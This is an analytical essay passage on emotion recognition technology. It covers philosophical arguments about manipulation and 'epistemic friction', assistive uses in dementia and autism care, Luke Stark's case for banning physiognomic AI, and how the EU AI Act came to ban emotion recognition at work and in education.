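Until someone runs such experiments, the case against accurate systems must rest mostly on philosophical argument. Farina, in *From knowing too little to knowing too much*, defines manipulation as an injustice that gives someone a mental state they would not otherwise have had. The standard example is Iago, whose lies make Othello jealous. Victims typically cannot see the real reasons for the manipulator's behaviour. The manipulator need not intend harm, since carelessness can be enough. On this definition, even a faulty product could manipulate Maria if its vendor neglected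 to test it and it made her ashamed of a temper she does not have.

Deliberate manipulation is harder with a faulty system, because a manipulator who cannot recognise emotions cannot check whether an attempt has worked. Farina calls this "knowing too little" and thinks better technology may fix it. That would create the opposite problem, "knowing too much". People use their emotions to decide what to do, and their decisions are their own partly because they can weigh their own motives. A system that could reliably bring on or calm an emotion could therefore interfere with a decision without forcing anyone.

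Farina assumes, though, that a well-designed system could control emotions as well as recognise them, but recognising an emotion isn't enough to control it. Knowing that Maria is anxious would help a salesman only if he also knew what to say to an anxious person, and if saying it worked on her.

Prégent describes harms that can occur even when no one is trying to manipulate anyone. She imagines "ideal" emotion recognition technologies, which reliably infer people's inner states in real time and adjust for individual and cultural differences. Even these, she argues, would damage the social uses of emotional expression. Suppose Maria apologises to a colleague, Tom, for snapping at him. She means it and intends to do better, but she is still irritated. She lowers her voice and looks sorry to show that she accepts the blame. If Tom is wearing glasses that detect her emotions and display "irritated",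 he may reject a sincere apology. A doctor would similarly struggle to steady a frightened patient by hiding her own worry if the patient's glasses revealed it.

Prégent argues that expressions often do more than report a feeling. They can also make a commitment or offer comfort, and they work partly because other people have to interpret them and can change their minds. She calls this need for interpretation "epistemic friction". She argues that the technology's accuracy could therefore be a reason to restrict it in some settings.

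Companies that sell emotion recognition reply that transparency makes people more honest. They have a point in some cases. A woman whose violent partner keeps apologising might be safer if she knew he felt no remorse. Tom might also learn that irritation and regret can go together, much as people learn not to take every sigh personally. Prégent's argument is most convincing when someone with authority treats the reading as conclusive. It applies less to an advertiser that secretly uses the reading to choose a banner ad, because nobody in the conversation sees the reading.

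### Benefits in care and health

Researchers in affective computing point to people the technology could help. Stark and Hoey's own example was software that guides people with dementia through everyday tasks. Someone with dementia may be unable to say that an instruction has frightened them, so even an uncertain guess about their emotion could be better than repeating the instruction in the same tone. If the guess is wrong, the software can try something else, and the mistake doesn't reduce the person's pay.

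For autism, there is evidence from a randomised trial of 71 children, which Catalin Voss and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2019. Some of the children used, at home, smart glasses that named the expressions on their relatives' faces. After six weeks, these children had improved more than the others on a standard measure of social skills. Three other main measures also favoured the glasses, but not by enough to rule out chance. The glasses gave their readings to the child, who had the most to gain from them, whereas the readings at Maria's company go to her manager.

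Developers hope that digital phenotyping will catch mental health crises early. Stark discusses Ginger.io, an app that learned a patient's normal patterns of movement and phone use and alerted the clinic when they changed. A patient with depression who has stopped leaving the house might then get a call before the next appointment. Stark worried that, whatever its medical value, the app would get doctors and patients used to constant surveillance as part of care. Farina is more willing to accept such tools where patients want help controlling an emotion that could endanger them. The patients' consent matters because it removes the secrecy that, on her account, makes influence manipulative.

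Stark has separate doubts about chatbots that act as therapists. In April 2025 he discussed a University of Toronto study in which people rated AI responses as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders. He told Lowey that developers train such tools "to never say the wrong thing if they can help it", whereas a good therapist sometimes has to make a client uncomfortable. He also doubted that a chatbot would tell people when they no longer needed therapy, since the company earns more if they keep subscribing. Researchers can test these predictions about chatbots' behavior by following patients over time. Human therapists who charge by the session also earn more when clients stay, though professional bodies can discipline them for keeping a client too long.

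## What Stark wants the law to do, and the objections

Stark's fourth premise is that notice, consent and human review cannot remedy the harms of emotion recognition, so governments should restrict or ban it. His statements differ on how much of it to ban.

### Narrow uses or abolition?

In December 2021, when Stark had just won a grant to study emotion AI in Canadian hiring, Yin's *Can machines really read our emotions?* (2021) quoted his hope that policymakers and technologists would restrict the technology to "extremely narrow and tailored cases, if they're used at all". Four months later, Stone's profile summarized Stark, without quoting him, as advising only against high-stakes uses. In the same year, Stark and Hutson wrote that physiognomic AI, a wider category in which they include emotion recognition, should be "banned for all intents and purposes".

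These statements were made too close together to suggest a change of mind, and they are mostly consistent, since anyone who wants to abolish a technology will also oppose its high-stakes uses. In *Facial Recognition & Canadian Youth*, Stark (2021) took a position between abolition and narrow use. He wanted Canadian privacy law to regulate all physiognomic AI, "ideally to the point of elimination in most sectors". He would allow facial recognition in a few tightly controlled specialist jobs, such as assisting surgeons, but not in education or hiring. He counted software that analyses facial expressions as facial recognition, so the essay covers emotion recognition from faces, but not from voices or text.

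The statements do conflict over assistive technology. Stark and Hutson wrote that the wish to use physiognomic AI for accessibility or assistance "should be dismissed", yet a year earlier Stark and Hoey had used software for people with dementia as a sympathetic example. Stark could argue that a program that detects a man's fear and rephrases an instruction is not physiognomic, because it infers nothing about his character or abilities, but he does not seem to have said so. His remark to Yin is probably the best guide to his view, since it is in his own words, concerns emotion recognition specifically and does not rule out the dementia software.

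### Four proposals for American lawmakers

Stark and Hutson made four proposals. The first was abolition as a matter of principle, and the other three would write that principle into existing branches of American law.

One proposal uses consumer protection law. Stark and Hutson want legislatures to declare physiognomic AI unfair and deceptive *per se*, so that nobody would have to argue over the accuracy of each product. The Federal Trade Commission and the states can already act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but they usually have to prove their case against each one. The federal test for unfairness has also become harder to meet. Regulators once asked whether a practice was immoral or oppressive, but since 1980 the Commission has mainly asked whether it causes a substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. Under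 that test, a vendor could argue that shorter queues are worth a few false alarms.

American law has treated phrenology, judging people by the shape of their skulls, in a similar way. Azusa, California, forbade anyone to practise it for a fee, and Georgia lets counties ban it along with fortune-telling and astrology. A 2020 bill in Washington State, which did not become law, would have extended the approach to "artificial intelligence-enabled profiling" in public places and in important decisions about people. Its definition of profiling included inferring someone's state of mind, so it would have covered emotion recognition whether or not that counts as physiognomy.

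Stark and Hutson would also add physiognomic AI to the practices that biometric privacy laws forbid. Their model is an Illinois act that lets people sue companies over the use of their body data and bars companies from selling it. Stark notes that in 2020 four Illinois teenagers sued TikTok under the act, saying the app had measured their faces without explicit consent. TikTok later agreed to pay $92 million to settle a group of privacy suits. But a company can comply with much of the Illinois act by getting a signature, so copying the act would not be enough without the added prohibition.

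Their last proposal would keep physiognomic AI out of places of public accommodation, such as hotels, restaurants and stadiums. A theatre could not use it to decide whom to admit.

Consumer law and public accommodation law would give Maria, the claims handler with the webcam, little protection because she is neither a customer nor a guest of her employer. Lawmakers would have to extend these laws to protect her well, as the Washington bill did by including employment decisions. A biometric law with an outright prohibition would protect her better.

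### The case against procedural safeguards

Stark and Hutson argue that human review is not enough. They ask readers to imagine phrenologists with calipers working throughout public life. Giving each phrenologist a supervisor would not stop the skull measuring. In their view, procedural safeguards make such a system look legitimate by shifting the debate from whether to use it to how to use it. They also draw on the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who argues that companies can substitute audits, policies and paper trails for obeying the purpose of a privacy law.

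The comparison is less persuasive for emotion recognition than for phrenology, because a scowl is weak evidence of anger, while skull shape is no evidence of character. Stark and Hutson also group together safeguards of very different strength. A notice on Maria's screen would change almost nothing. But a regulator could require vendors to prove that a product works before they sell it, much as drug companies must run trials, and most drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Ong moves toward such a rule by proposing that developers should have to show that their systems are valid. Requiring proof before sale would probably keep Maria's dashboard off the market, and it would spare regulators the product-by-product fight that Stark and Hutson fear, because the vendor would have to supply the proof.

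Requiring proof of accuracy would not protect Maria from a system that correctly exposed anger she was trying to hide. Stark's argument against safeguards is much stronger for this harm, because Maria could not freely refuse consent and her manager would be the reviewer.

There is also the practical objection that opposing weaker rules could leave workers with nothing if no legislature is about to pass a ban. Stark and Hutson cite the lawyer Lindsey Barrett in support of banning facial recognition, but note her view that procedural rules are better than no regulation at all. They accept the risk of opposing such rules because they think weak rules would make a later ban less likely. They may be right, but the EU's first draft required notice when emotion recognition was used, and its final law banned some of the same uses.

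In April 2025, Stark warned Lowey that officials can break rules on data use, citing the conduct of the current American administration. His remedy is to limit what organisations collect, which is harder to do with emotions than with face scans. An airport can stop scanning faces, but an insurer may need to record its calls for other reasons, and it can run emotion software on the recordings years later. A collection rule would therefore have to limit the recordings or treat every "angry" label as newly collected data. The second option seems more workable, and it would keep the company from ever creating a file of Maria's moods that a later manager could misuse.

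### How the EU came to ban some emotion recognition

The European Commission's draft AI Act, published in April 2021, banned social scoring by public authorities, which means rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality and treating them worse as a result. Stark and Hutson wrote that the draft's prohibitions "fall squarely within those we argue for". But the draft did not ban emotion recognition. It required users of the software to inform the people exposed to it. Police and border authorities could use it, but the draft classed that use as high-risk and made it subject to duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight.

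In June 2021 the EU's two data protection bodies, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, went further, calling the inference of people's emotions "highly undesirable" and asking for it to be prohibited except in "very specified cases, such as some health purposes". Stark and Hutson quoted this call in support of abolition, though its health exception is closer to what Stark told Yin.

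Stark seems to have had no further connection with the Act. The CV he circulated in 2024 lists no submissions to the EU or evidence given to Canadian parliamentary committees, although it has no heading for either. He does not appear to have commented publicly on the final Act.

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a text that would have banned emotion recognition in law enforcement, border management, the workplace and education, according to the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposes such bans. Negotiations with national governments removed the police and border bans that December. The other two bans became Article 5(1)(f), which has applied since 2 February 2025. It forbids companies to sell or use AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's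 worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's preamble justifies the ban with a version of Stark's second and third premises. It cites emotion recognition's limited reliability, lack of specificity and limited generalisability, the same shortcomings that Barrett and her colleagues identified in 2019. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education. Lawmakers therefore banned the technology in those two settings and mostly left it alone elsewhere.

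In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to read the ban. They are not binding, but they settle several practical points:

- Job applicants count as being in the workplace.
- The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as faces, voices and the rhythm of someone's typing, but not from the words a person writes.
- Tiredness is a physical state and not an emotion, so an employer may use a system that warns a driver who is nodding off.
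- The medical exception does not let employers monitor general stress or look for burnout.

Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition outside work and education have had to tell the people exposed to it, with an exception for some lawful uses against crime. The final Act also classes emotion recognition in general as high-risk. The duties that come with that classification were due to start on the same day, but the EU delayed them, and as of December 2026 they do not yet apply. A July 2026 podcast listing on StationLM's *Emotion recognition and biometric categorization regulation* page gives the deadlines as 2027 and 2028, which fits the delay that the Commission proposed in November 2025.

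### Five cases compared

The table compares the Act with Stark's position. Where he has not addressed a case directly, the position given is inferred from his other statements.

| Case | EU AI Act | Stark |
|---|---|---|
| Job interview scored on face or voice | Banned | Opposed: stated for faces, inferred for voices |
| Classroom camera that reads pupils' moods | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Opposed: stated |
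| Call-centre software that detects a customer's anger | Allowed if the company tells the customer | Probably opposed: inferred |
| Border check that reads travellers' emotions | Not banned by the emotion rule, but high-risk | Opposed: inferred |
| Dementia aid that responds to fear or frustration | Allowed, with notice, and high-risk | Unclear: his statements conflict |

Stark's position and the Act overlap on job interviews, but the Act's ban covers less. In *The phrenological turn*, Tampu imagines an applicant who silently repeats "eye contact" like a mantra while an AI interviews him. An employer in the EU may not score the emotions on his face, but may still use software to analyse what he says, as HireVue continued to do after it gave up facial analysis. Hiring software is subject to separate rules for high-risk systems. Stark and Hutson's definition could also cover scoring his answers,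 since it includes judging people's capabilities from their behaviour.

Stark wanted Canada to ban facial recognition at every level of education. His example was Lockport, a town in New York State whose school district spent $1.4 million on a Canadian company's surveillance software. After parents and civil liberties groups protested, the state legislature passed a two-year moratorium in 2020. The Lockport software scanned for particular people and objects, not moods, but Stark's objections to facial analysis in schools apply to both uses.

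Under the Commission's guidelines, a call centre may not use webcams and voice recognition to track its employees' anger, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger. On a single call, Maria's employer could lawfully analyse the caller's voice but not hers. If the dashboard shows that her callers are often angry, her manager may still mark her down, and the company will have judged her through other people's emotions. Stark would probably also object on the customer's behalf, since somebody with a claim to settle can't easily hang up when a recording announces the software. But if the only result is that an angry caller reaches a more experienced agent, the stakes are low, and Stark's advice, as Stone summarises it, would not rule it out.

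Stark's position on border checks is easier to infer. Between 2016 and 2019 the EU funded iBorderCtrl, which tried to detect lies from travellers' facial movements. Travellers cannot refuse such a check without giving up the journey, and a wrong reading could lead to questioning or a missed flight. Stark made the same complaint about face scans at boarding gates, and he has called for a complete ban on facial recognition in law enforcement. The Parliament's 2023 text was closer to his likely position on border checks than the final Act is.

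### Objections from both sides

Companies that sell affective computing say the workplace ban covers harmless products. BlueSkeye, a firm that grew out of the University of Nottingham and has a commercial interest in the rules, wrote in *What does the EU AI Act mean for Affective Computing and Emotion AI?* that it found the EU's decision to single out emotion recognition "a bit more surprising" than its decision to single out biometric identification. Its chief executive, Michel Valstar, gave the example of software that trains doctors to be more empathetic. Business Reporter's *The ban of the EU's AI Act on emotion AI* repeats this example as something the ban might unintentionally prohibit.

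Valstar had a point, and the Commission's guidelines later addressed much of it. They allow emotion recognition for personal training at work if the results do not reach the human resources department and cannot affect the person's assessment or promotion. This is awkward for Stark, because limiting who may see a reading is a procedural safeguard, and it seems reasonable here. But it depends on the hospital keeping its promise, which is the weakness Stark described to Lowey.

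The Center for Data Innovation goes further and argues that most critiques of emotion recognition "do not stand up to scrutiny". It disputes the fear that Western governments will follow China, which has used the technology to watch its Uyghur population. Stark's argument does not depend on the comparison with China, because an insurance company in a democracy can also take Maria off the phones.

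Stark and Hutson expected opponents to say that better data would fix the systems and that a ban would stifle innovation. They answered that nobody can reliably judge people's character from the outside, and that gathering enough data to try would require far more surveillance. The surveillance argument is safer because it holds even if the systems improve. On innovation, they noted that phrenology was sometimes profitable too. This shows that profit doesn't justify a harmful product, but a ban could still prevent useful ones. The EU reduces that risk by exempting AI systems made solely for scientific research, so psychologists can keep testing what faces reveal.

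Their answer on disability is weaker. They point out that phrenologists also believed they were making society fairer, and that software that monitors online exams can discriminate against disabled students. Good intentions are not enough, but neither example shows that a dementia aid harms its user. The trial of smart glasses for autistic children is evidence that some assistive uses deserve consideration.

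Microsoft made an exception of this kind. In June 2022 it announced that it would remove emotion inference from its facial analysis service, citing the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are and the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups of people. Existing customers had a year to stop using the feature, but Microsoft kept the option of using it in Seeing AI, an app that describes the surroundings to blind people. Opponents of bans could cite the removal as proof that companies can correct themselves. However, Amazon continued to offer emotion labels in its own face-analysis service, so customers could still get them there.

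Other critics think the EU did too little. The HKS Student Policy Review's *George Orwell's Dystopian World is Coming to Life* calls the European regulation "by no means sufficient", and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which complained about HireVue, wants a total ban. Prégent (2025) raises another objection in the title of a short piece, *Is there not an obvious loophole in the AI act's ban* on emotion recognition. A company could look for a loophole by, for example, analysing employees' emails instead of their faces, or describing a mood monitor as a safety device.

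A less obvious gap is in the definition of emotion recognition. McStay, in *Soft law for unintentional empathy*, argues that the Act relies on "reductive and physiognomic conceptions of emotion" and that some systems respond to people's feelings without labelling those feelings. Suppose Maria's employer replaces the dashboard with an AI assistant that speaks more gently whenever her voice tightens. If the assistant never produces the word "angry", a regulator may struggle to show that it infers an emotion. Stark and Hutson's definition has the same problem, because it also depends on finding an inference about the person. McStay suggests filling the gap with soft law, such as detailed guidance for research ethics committees, which is the kind of safeguard Stark distrusts.
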